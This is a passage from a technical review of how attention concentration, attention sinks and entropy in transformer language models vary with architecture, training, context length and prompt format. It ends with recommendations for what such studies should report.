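Attention broadens again in the last layers of Bloom 1.7B, the only model without RoPE that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared. Bloom uses ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed penalty from each score in proportion to distance. With m for a head's slope:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d − m(i − j)

The 16 heads in each layer of Bloom 1.7B have slopes from about 0.71 to 0.004. If every token had the same content score, the head with the steepest slope would put 51% of its weight on the current token and 25% on the previous one, while the head with the shallowest would spread its weight over hundreds of tokens. Every slope lowers the previous token's score relative to the current token's, so a head could focus sharply on the previous token only if that token's content score were high enough to make up the difference.

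This supports the researchers' view that Bloom can't easily form sharp positional patterns. But ALiBi is the same in every layer, so it doesn't explain why Bloom's attention is sharp in the middle and broad only at the end. Perhaps sinks weaken near the end, as in other models, and Bloom has few positional heads to replace them. To test this properly, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in position encoding.

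Gemma 7B shortens the vectors of all tokens but the first, instead of lengthening the first token's vector. It lengthens the shortened vectors again in the last layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace Gemma's long initial vectors to the embedding layer, since no other component comes before them. They believe these long vectors are also why Gemma's early layers have heads in which tokens attend to themselves.

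Gemma's long embeddings could affect attention only indirectly, because RMSNorm removes differences in length before attention. If a token's vector has length 50 and a layer adds a vector of length 1, its direction hardly changes. Gemma's early heads may therefore work with nearly unaltered embeddings for more layers than heads in other models do. The researchers did not test this by training or running a version with shorter embeddings.

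### Sink logits and alternating windows

In gpt-oss, each head's softmax includes a learned bias, called a sink logit, which gives the head somewhere other than the first token to put surplus weight. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) sets this logit to 0 at the start of training in the models it compares. If 1,000 tokens also score 0, the sink logit takes only 0.1% of the weight, and it has to grow to 6.9 before it takes half. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, the sink logit gates a head's output just as weight on the first token does. Researchers who rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1 before computing entropy need to report the sink logit's share separately.

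Even though gpt-oss has sink logits, many heads in its middle layers still attend to the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that heads use this token to add a constant vector to their output, which a sink logit can't do.

The sink rate in gpt-oss also rises and falls from one layer to the next. The researchers think this is because every other layer limits attention to a 128-token window, so later queries can't attend to the first token. In a text of 1,024 tokens, only the first 128 queries in a windowed layer can attend to it. The first token's average attention weight in that layer therefore can't exceed 0.125, so at a threshold of 0.3 the sink rate must be 0.

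But their prompt for the 120-billion-parameter model was a single GSM8K problem. These problems average only 78 tokens in the sample that Chen and colleagues used, so every query could probably still attend to the first token. The heads in windowed layers may instead have learned not to depend on that token, because it was outside the window for most queries in long training texts.

### Gated attention

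Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads a direct way to reduce their output. For each query, a gate computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the current token's vector xᵢ and multiplies the head's output by them:

gated outputᵢ = σ(xᵢW) ⊙ outputᵢ

Here σ is the sigmoid function, W is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested the gate in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token.

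The gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% on average across all layers, and from 83% to 4% in layer 21. The model without a gate had strong sinks from layer 6 onward, while the gated model had none in any layer. In the last layer, the gate strengthened an existing tendency to attend to individual tokens.

The researchers also varied where the gate acted and what it could depend on.

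| Gate | Mean gate value | Weight on first token | Mean largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One value per number in the head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads in a layer | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the value vectors instead | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
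| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Can't close below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that depends on the query and can close almost fully. A gate on the value vectors, which depends on the source token instead of the query, cut the largest activations by a factor of eight but left almost 30% of the attention weight on the first token. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks can form without massive activations.

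Removing the sink doesn't explain all of the improvement in perplexity. The gate whose values couldn't go below 0.5 barely changed the sink, yet it produced nearly half the improvement of the best gate. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linearity that a gate adds between the value and output matrices.

The gate also changes what a depth profile can reveal, because a gated head can spread its attention over the whole text and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. The gate reduced the mean size of the numbers in the attention output from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the level in the ungated model. Both models therefore keep most head outputs small, though the ungated model apparently does so with a sink.

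Gating could raise measured entropy substantially. A query with 83% of its attention weight on the first of 1,000 tokens can have an entropy of at most 1.63 nats. If that share falls to 4%, the limit rises to 6.80 nats. Qiu and colleagues report first-token weights by layer but not entropy, so it isn't clear how close gated heads come to the higher limit.

A more radical change drops the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that models with up to 1 billion parameters formed no sinks when a sigmoid replaced softmax and each token's weight no longer depended on other tokens' scores.

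### Hybrid models

A hybrid model has standard attention in only some of its layers. The others use linear attention, which, as *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains, summarises the earlier text in a state of fixed size. In one simple version, with a decay vector aₜ for each token, the state Sₜ and the output are

Sₜ = diag(aₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ,  outputₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Expanding the recursion gives the coefficient that multiplies the value vector of an earlier token j, where c runs over the numbers in the key:

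wₜⱼ = Σ_c qₜ,c kⱼ,c Πᵣ₌ⱼ₊₁ᵗ aᵣ,c

These coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so entropy, top-k mass and sink rate don't apply to them without a new definition.

Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the internals of models, has a head viewer on its *Qwen3.6-27B* page that lists attention heads in only every fourth layer of Alibaba's model (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 63, counting from 0). Each of these 16 layers has 24 heads. A depth profile of this model would have 16 points, with none for the first three layers. Its first point can't be compared directly with the first layer of an ordinary transformer, because the linear-attention layers before it have already moved information between tokens.

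Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, ask whether sinks persist in hybrid models with very long contexts. They plan to test Kimi K3, which has a one-million-token window and uses standard attention in 24 of its 93 layers, but their reported results come from four eight-layer models with about 1 million parameters, on texts of 96 to 768 tokens.

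The models had to retrieve a value that followed a given key earlier in the text. In the fourth model, layers also combined the outputs of earlier layers using learned weights instead of adding them up. These are the results at 96 tokens, over three training runs per model.

| Model | Layers measured | Weight on first token (± standard deviation) | Entropy (nats) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
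| Standard attention | 8 | 31.6% ± 19.8 | 1.63 | 32.0% |
| With a gate | 8 | 26.1% ± 17.5 | 1.40 | 28.1% |
| Hybrid | 2 | 18.3% ± 10.3 | 2.25 | 6.0% |
| Hybrid with weighted layer outputs | 2 | 20.2% ± 18.0 | 2.48 | 5.7% |

Rizwan and colleagues call the gate comparison inconclusive. The three runs of the standard model put 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5% of their attention on the first token, a spread much larger than the gate's apparent effect. The gates also averaged 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' best version. They were open most of the time, so heads may still have needed an attention sink.

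The hybrid results are weak evidence about hybrid models in general. These models didn't learn the task, on which random guessing would give 8.3% accuracy. The researchers also left out a correction that lets Kimi's linear layers overwrite old content in the state, and the hybrid averages cover two layers instead of eight.

Changing the training objective had a much larger effect. The standard model was trained to predict the next token in both the text and the answer. When the researchers trained it to predict only the answer, the attention weight on the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, while accuracy stayed about the same. All three runs with the full objective had larger sinks than the three with the answer-only objective, though with six runs that would happen by chance one time in 20. The result fits the idea that sinks form when many queries must produce an output but have little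 worth attending to.

### Model size and the layout of heads

Chen and colleagues attribute the similar head-by-head entropy maps of the two Qwen3 models, and the different map of LLaMA 3.2 1B, to architecture.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Vector length | Feed-forward width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 16 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 16 | 2,048 | 6,144 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 2,048 | 8,192 |

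Three models can't establish such a rule, because they cover only two layouts, and each layout comes from a single company with its own training data and methods. Sink strength can also differ between training runs of the same architecture, and Rizwan and colleagues found a fivefold range.

Having the same number of layers and heads also can't explain a match between individual heads in two models. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping the complete weights of two heads leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, and the layout can't determine whether head 3 or head 11 attends broadly. If the Qwen maps match head by head, the two models probably share something else, such as related starting weights.

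In the TruthfulQA measurements, Qwen3-1.7B and the DeepSeek model had very different profiles although both have 28 layers. Depth alone therefore doesn't determine the profile, though the full layout still might. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need to train several layouts on the same data, with several random initializations for each.

### How the profile develops during training

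Attention usually starts out broad and becomes more concentrated early in training. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured total attention entropy in saved versions of OLMo 1B, an open model trained for 738,000 steps. The entropy dropped sharply at first and then declined slowly. They suggest that the model learns to focus on contextually important tokens, but the growth of attention sinks would also lower the total.

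In Pythia 410M, sinks developed within the first 0.7% of training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues date them to around step 1,000 of 143,000, but they checked no steps between 1 and 1,000, so the sinks could have appeared at any point in that interval. They used only one prompt for this test.

Chen and colleagues followed individual heads in a 16-layer model with 573 million parameters, trained for 5,035 steps on 20 billion tokens. Entropy generally fell across the layers early in training, while their order from broadest to sharpest attention stayed mostly the same. The variance of entropy between heads rose quickly and then declined in deep layers, but increased slowly throughout training in shallow ones. The researchers conclude that heads take on different functions earlier in deep layers than in shallow ones.

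The rise and decline could also come from heads turning into sinks one after another. Suppose every head starts with a normalised entropy of 0.9 and drops to 0.2 when it becomes a sink. With a share p of the heads converted, the variance is

0.7² p(1 − p)

The variance is 0 at the start, 0.12 when half the heads have converted and 0.04 when 90% have. It falls again because the heads have become more alike. Plotting the weight on the first token alongside entropy would help distinguish this from each head developing its own function.

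Layer 1 was an exception, with almost no variance between heads because all of them stayed near maximum entropy. First-layer heads can differ more in a finished model. In Qwen3-0.6B, only three of the layer's 16 heads attended broadly on every task.

### Entropy collapse

Attention entropy can also fall when training fails. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) use "entropy collapse" to mean abnormally low attention entropy accompanied by an unstable or diverging loss. When they doubled the usual learning rate of an image transformer, entropy fell to near zero throughout the network and training diverged.

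To test whether low entropy can cause training instability, researchers multiplied all attention scores by 10 partway through training. Doing so at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, sharply reduced entropy in the first layer and made training unstable. At epoch 50 the drop was smaller, and the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. Sharper attention can therefore trigger instability, though the outcome depends on when it happens.

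Zhai and colleagues also proved how low entropy can go for a given size of the weights. With T for the number of tokens, and σ for the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices multiplied by that of XXᵀ, where X contains the token vectors:

H ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β), where β = exp(−σ√(T/(T − 1)))

For 1,000 tokens, the minimum entropy is 6.40 nats at σ = 5, 0.48 at σ = 10 and 0.005 at σ = 15. A modest increase in the weights can therefore make extremely sharp attention possible, but the actual entropy can still be much higher than the minimum.

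σReparam divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value and multiplies it by a learned number, which prevents the weights from growing suddenly. With σReparam, an image model that had diverged under seven of eight training settings trained successfully under all eight, even without its normalisation layers.

Near-zero entropy in some heads of a finished language model isn't evidence of collapse. Zhai and colleagues describe a failure during training in which the weight table keeps a high rank, so different queries still draw on different tokens. A head with zero entropy can have full rank, if every token attends to itself, or a rank of 1, if every token attends to the same sink. The later OLMo results also show that a steep early fall in average entropy can be part of successful training.

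Later experiments with gated attention linked greater stability to weaker sinks. Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters at twice their usual peak learning rate. Perplexity was 9.20 without a gate and 7.33 with one. In a longer run at the same rate, the ungated model diverged and the gated one reached 7.08. But extra normalisation after each block worked nearly as well in the shorter run, with a perplexity of 7.41. Limiting the size of what each block added to the residual stream did not prevent the failures, so large activations in the stream can't be the only cause. The researchers didn't track entropy in these runs, so whether the failures involved entropy collapse is unknown.

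## How prompt, position and context length change the measures

The same trained model can give different concentration figures for different texts. Length has the most predictable effect, because softmax divides the weight over every visible token. Suppose one token's score exceeds all the others, which are equal, by g. Its weight among n tokens is

α = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

If one token's score before the softmax is 10 higher than the others, which are all equal, it gets 0.96 of the attention weight among 1,000 tokens but only 0.18 among 100,000. To keep 0.96 in the longer text, its score would have to be 14.6 higher than the others.

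Normalised entropy distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.61 nats in a text of any length. Dividing by ln n gives 0.67 for 1,000 tokens and 0.40 for 100,000, so the head looks sharper in the longer text even though it still spreads its weight over 100 tokens.

### Why softmax disperses

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general limit. Let δ be the spread of a query's scores, the highest minus the lowest. The best case for any one token is to have the highest score while all the others have the lowest, so its weight can't exceed roughly

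α ≤ e^δ / n

If the spread of attention scores stays below a fixed ceiling as the text gets longer, every attention weight must fall towards zero, which the researchers call dispersion. They also prove that such a ceiling exists at every layer of any transformer with a finite vocabulary, because the model starts from a finite set of embeddings, its feed-forward networks are continuous functions, and attention only averages vectors.

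The theorem doesn't give the context length at which dispersion starts to matter. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average spread was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. A head with a spread of 5.82 can put at most 8% of its weight on one token at that length, but up to 81% in a text of 78 tokens. The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and a head with that spread could still put half its weight on one token in a text of 2.6 million. Some heads are therefore close to the limit on concentration in ordinary documents, while others would reach it only in texts longer than most models can process.

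The limit is also generous, because it assumes that every added token gets the lowest possible score. Real text adds close competitors as well.

Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread out as they doubled the number of items. They also found that attention entropy in the first layer of Gemma 2B rose when they gave it longer lists of numbers. The Gemma result is weaker evidence, because first-layer heads tend to be broad and the entropy of a perfectly even head also rises with length.

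### Scaling scores with the logarithm of length

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the text. If that factor is s ln n, a lead of g becomes sg ln n, and the weight is

α = n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1)

As the context grows, a token's share of the attention weight rises if sg is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose s is set so that the factor equals 1 at 1,000 tokens. When the context grows from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens, the share of a token with a lead of 10 rises from 0.96 to 0.99. The share of a token with a lead of 5.5 falls from 0.20 to 0.09, but without scaling it would fall to 0.002.

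*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) tested this kind of scaling on translation. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and was tested on longer ones. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) adds a scaling parameter. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, each head learns its own value for this parameter. Models with Scalable-Softmax kept a much lower loss than standard models on texts much longer than their training length.

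Scaling attention scores too much also does harm. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which weak scaling makes all token vectors collapse to one direction, while strong scaling leaves each token attending only to itself. The boundary is at log n, where n is the context length. The paper offers this as a justification for the scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context.

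Other analyses had arrived at √(log n) or (log n)². Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how many tokens score close to the top one. In the calculation above, every other token scores lower than the top one by the same amount, which leads to log n. If the scores instead follow a bell curve, the highest one moves further from the average as the text grows, and a factor of √(log n) is enough. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) assumes bell-curve scores and derives a factor of roughly that form that varies with position. Its models could handle texts at least 16 times longer than those in training.

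Concentration can therefore change differently with context length in a model that scales its scores than in one that doesn't, even if the two models' profiles match at 1,000 tokens.

### Measurements at different lengths

Zhu and colleagues measured how the sparsity degree of ChatGLM2-6B changes with context length in a needle test, which hides one fact in a long text. The last column gives the number of tokens an average query needs to cover 95% of its attention weight, calculated from their averages.

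| Text length | Share of the weight table the model could drop | Tokens needed per query |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 88.00% | 250 |
| 8K | 90.74% | 380 |
| 16K | 92.52% | 610 |
| 32K | 93.88% | 1,000 |
| 64K | 94.89% | 1,670 |
| 128K | 95.84% | 2,730 |

When the text becomes 32 times longer, the number of tokens needed to reach the coverage target grows 11-fold. As in Li's measurements, attention is concentrated on a smaller share of the text but on more tokens. Coverage targets of 90% and 98% give similar increases, of about 9-fold and 12-fold. A head that spread its attention evenly would have a sparsity degree of 5% at every length, and a head that always needed the same 250 tokens would reach 99.6% at 128K. The average head is between these extremes, though filler text in a needle test may be easier to ignore than the body of a report.

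*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the sink rate tends to fall in longer texts, especially with a strict threshold, and recommends fixing the length, for example at 64 tokens. Dispersion can explain the fall. Suppose that in one head the first token's score is always 5 higher than every other token's. Averaged over all queries, the first token gets 0.83 of the weight in a text of 64 tokens and 0.12 in one of 4,096. With the usual threshold of 0.3, the head counts as a sink only in the short text.

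Which heads attend far back seems to depend much less on context length. In *Autonomy-of-Heads*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) mapped the average attention distance of every head in Qwen2.5-7B at lengths from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the pattern across layers and heads stayed largely the same. They could also predict a good part of this pattern from the query and key matrices alone. Heads tended to attend further back when a few directions dominated how they matched queries to keys. In Llama 3.1 8B, limiting such heads to the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens quickly destroyed the model's ability to find a passkey in 32,000 tokens, while limiting the other heads had little effect.

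However, the concentration of attention can change greatly while the map of distances stays stable. A head that attends only to the first token has an average distance of about 2,000 tokens at a context length of 4K and 50,000 at 100K, so it is among the most far-reaching heads at both lengths. It would still be among them if dispersion had spread half its weight over the whole text.

### Rising entropy while a model writes

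Each generated token lengthens the context. In the TruthfulQA study, Adeseye and colleagues compared the first and last fifths of each answer and found that attention entropy rose in all four models. They describe this as attention becoming more diffuse, perhaps because later tokens have more context to integrate. But the number of visible tokens also rose, by a factor of two to six. The context lengths in the table are estimates for the middle of each fifth, based on average prompt and answer lengths.

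| Model | Visible tokens | Entropy | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 82 → 370 | 1.45 → 2.12 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32 → 139 | 2.05 → 2.62 | 0.59 → 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 19 → 39 | 1.77 → 2.05 | 0.60 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66 → 411 | 1.53 → 2.25 | 0.37 → 0.37 |

After normalisation, entropy rises slightly in one model, stays level in another and falls in two. In all four, raw entropy rises by about 0.4 nats for each unit increase in ln n, although the models differ greatly in how broad their attention is. These estimates are rough because answers vary in length, but the growing context could account for most of the rise in raw entropy, without any change in how the models attend as an answer progresses.

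### Which layers respond to the text

Attention to the first token also varies with the content of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ranked 20,000 educational web texts by how much attention they drew to the first token, then compared the top and bottom of the ranking in Pythia 410M, Bloom 1.7B and Qwen2 7B. Mixing in the early layers was almost the same in both groups, but attention to the first token differed in the middle and last layers.

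Some difference in sink strength was inevitable, because the researchers had sorted the texts by it. They attribute the variation in later layers to the complexity of the prompt, but length may also have contributed. They truncated only texts longer than 4,096 tokens, so the two groups may have differed in length. If they did, attention would have spread over more tokens in the group with longer texts, and this alone would have weakened its sinks.

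The sink rate varies little between broad categories of text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tested four models on 100 samples from each of 17 domains, including computer code, legal opinions, e-mails and mathematics problems. The rates were similar across domains with a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3, and fluctuated slightly at 0.4. Sequences of random tokens also produced strong sinks.

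| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

These rates can hide a lot of variation between texts, because a head counts as a sink whether its weight on the first token is 0.95 or 0.35.

### Heads that are idle on some texts

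In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B, counting from 0, is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text, where its attention is concentrated on the first token. Deleting the head's output on Wikipedia text does not change the model's loss.

One experiment trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text to study how such a head arises. Most characters followed from the one before with fixed probabilities, but after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the model had to copy the character before the trigger. The feed-forward network learned the fixed probabilities, and the attention head learned the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character. Everywhere else, it attended to the BOS token, whose value vector had become so short that the head added almost nothing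 to the output. The share of queries for which this head attends mainly to BOS therefore depends on how often triggers occur in the text.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores for finding idle heads in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. The scores included a head's average weight on the first token, its entropy and the length of its output. For each question in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they rescored every head and set the output of the apparently idle ones to zero. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

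That is far below the sink rates of 90% or more in the table, so most heads that count as sinks still do something useful. The length of a head's output relative to others in its layer was the best guide to which heads were idle in 8 of the 14 models, and among the best three in 13. Going by attention to the first token alone would have missed more than 7% of the idle heads. A head can also produce almost nothing by spreading its weight over several tokens with short value vectors, which no measure based only on weights can detect.

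Which heads were selected depended heavily on the score. When each score was used to pick about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the two most similar selections shared only 58% of their combined heads. The 12% figure also comes from multiple-choice questions, and heads that are idle on those questions may be needed for writing code or a long answer.

### Repeated tokens

In the table of sink rates, repeating a single token removes the sink completely from three models but not from GPT-2 XL. The reason is that Mistral and LLaMA use RoPE, which changes queries and keys but not values. If a text is the same token t times over, with no BOS token before it, all value vectors in the first layer are equal. Their weighted average is the same vector v whatever the weights are:

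Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v = v

Every position then enters the second layer with the same vector, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. All positions have the vector of a first token, including its massive activation, so the attention weight that normally goes to one sink spreads over t sinks. GPT-2 XL adds a different position vector to each token, which keeps the first token distinct.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that when a fixed prefix is followed by more and more copies of a token, the last copy's vector approaches the vector of the token standing alone. This happens because attention disperses over the copies, leaving the prefix a smaller and smaller share of the weight. In LLaMA 2, 500 copies of "cat" or "the" after a BOS token and a short prefix were enough to make the first attention layer's output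 nearly the same as for a single token.

The repeated tokens then develop massive activations, as an ordinary first token does. In the middle layers, they attracted about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence. Disabling the neurons responsible for the massive activations made the vectors of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens much shorter.

Repeated tokens can make an idle head's attention look broad. If a head divides 90% of its weight evenly over 500 copies of a token, each copy gets 0.0018, and the head's entropy is at least 5.9 nats. The head may be just as idle as one that puts 90% of its weight on a single token, whose entropy can be as low as 0.33 nats. Padding could have this effect, as might the large blank areas in a coloured-grid puzzle.

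### Stable layers with changing heads

The Qwen3 and LLaMA profiles had a similar shape on all 11 tasks, even though single heads vary so much, because averaging removes most of the variation. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, each idle on a random 80% of prompts, with an entropy of 0.5 nats, and active on the rest, with an entropy of 3 nats. From one prompt to the next, the standard deviation is 1 nat for a single head's entropy and 0.18 nats for the layer's average. When the layer's average is also taken over 100 prompts, the number used per task, its standard deviation falls to 0.02 nats.

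This assumes that heads switch independently. The comparison of high-sink and low-sink texts suggests that many heads switch together, and averaging over heads doesn't remove a change they share. Averaging over prompts still removes it, provided each task contains a similar mixture of texts. Task averages can therefore be stable even when two individual prompts differ greatly.

A prompt's content can also change which tokens a head attends to without changing how many, in which case entropy may change little. Zhu and colleagues found noticeably different patterns in the same head on texts of similar length, and the country-matching head in Claude 3.5 Haiku shifted its attention when a single country name changed.

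### BOS tokens and chat templates

Researchers sometimes omit the BOS token, even though many models are designed for input that starts with it. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BOS always in first position, and omitting it at test time made the sink disappear. LLaMA 3 8B, by contrast, has a sink rate of 99% on texts that apparently lacked BOS, since the result for repeated tokens requires the first token to be one of the copies.

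The way training data is prepared may explain the contrast. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* describes a common practice of joining documents end to end and cutting the result into pieces of equal length. A piece can then start in the middle of a document, so a model trained this way learns to handle many different first tokens.

Omitting BOS also affects corrections for the sink. If a researcher leaves out position 1 before computing entropy, this removes the BOS marker from texts that have one and the first real word from texts that don't.

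A chat template adds role labels and other fixed tokens around the user's text. Adeseye and colleagues applied each model's own template where it had one, and the same questions averaged 46 tokens for LLaMA and 16 for the DeepSeek model, partly because their tokenizers also differ. Perfectly even attention has an entropy of 3.83 nats over 46 tokens and 2.77 over 16. On short questions, the template can therefore change raw entropy by an amount as large as many of the differences between layers. In a prompt of several thousand tokens, 30 more add little to the length, but the template's separators could still act as extra attention sinks.

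Training a model for chat seems to change less. The sink rate was 92.5% in the base version of LLaMA 2 7B and 92.9% in the chat version, and the two versions of LLaMA 3 8B differed by 0.2 points. Mistral 7B was an exception, falling from 97.5% to 88.3%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues likewise found little or no change after fine-tuning. Both comparisons are between models with different weights, so they don't isolate the effect of the chat template. That would require running one chat model on the same questions with and without the template.

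### What to report

A study that reports only a model's name and the average entropy for each layer omits most of what a reader needs to compare its figures with another study's. The following details would make them comparable.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Text length and the positions of the queries | A lead of 10 gives 96% of the weight at 1,000 tokens and 18% at 100,000 |
| Raw entropy, the base of the logarithm and the n used to normalise | Raw and normalised values can move in opposite directions as a text grows |
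| The k, coverage share or sink threshold | A head can pass one threshold and fail another |
| The exact input, including BOS, template and padding | These change the first token, the length and the number of sinks |
| The weight on each kind of sink, and results with and without them | An idle head and a selective head can have the same entropy |
| The source and number of texts | Individual prompts vary far more than averages over 100 |
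| The order of averaging, and the spread over heads and prompts | Heads can change while the layer average stays level |
| Any length scaling, attention windows or learned sink terms | These change how many tokens compete for the weight |
| Whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1 | The broad first layer may be called either |

The entry on sinks needs the most care, because delimiters and other punctuation can be sinks too. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that in DeepSeek-V4, as in gpt-oss, the first token can receive substantial attention despite a learned sink term, so the surplus weight is the first token's weight plus the sink term's.

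It would also help to report what a head that spreads its attention evenly would score on the same queries. In a 1,000-token text, for example, such a head gives the first token an average weight of 0.0075 over all queries but 0.001 at the last query.
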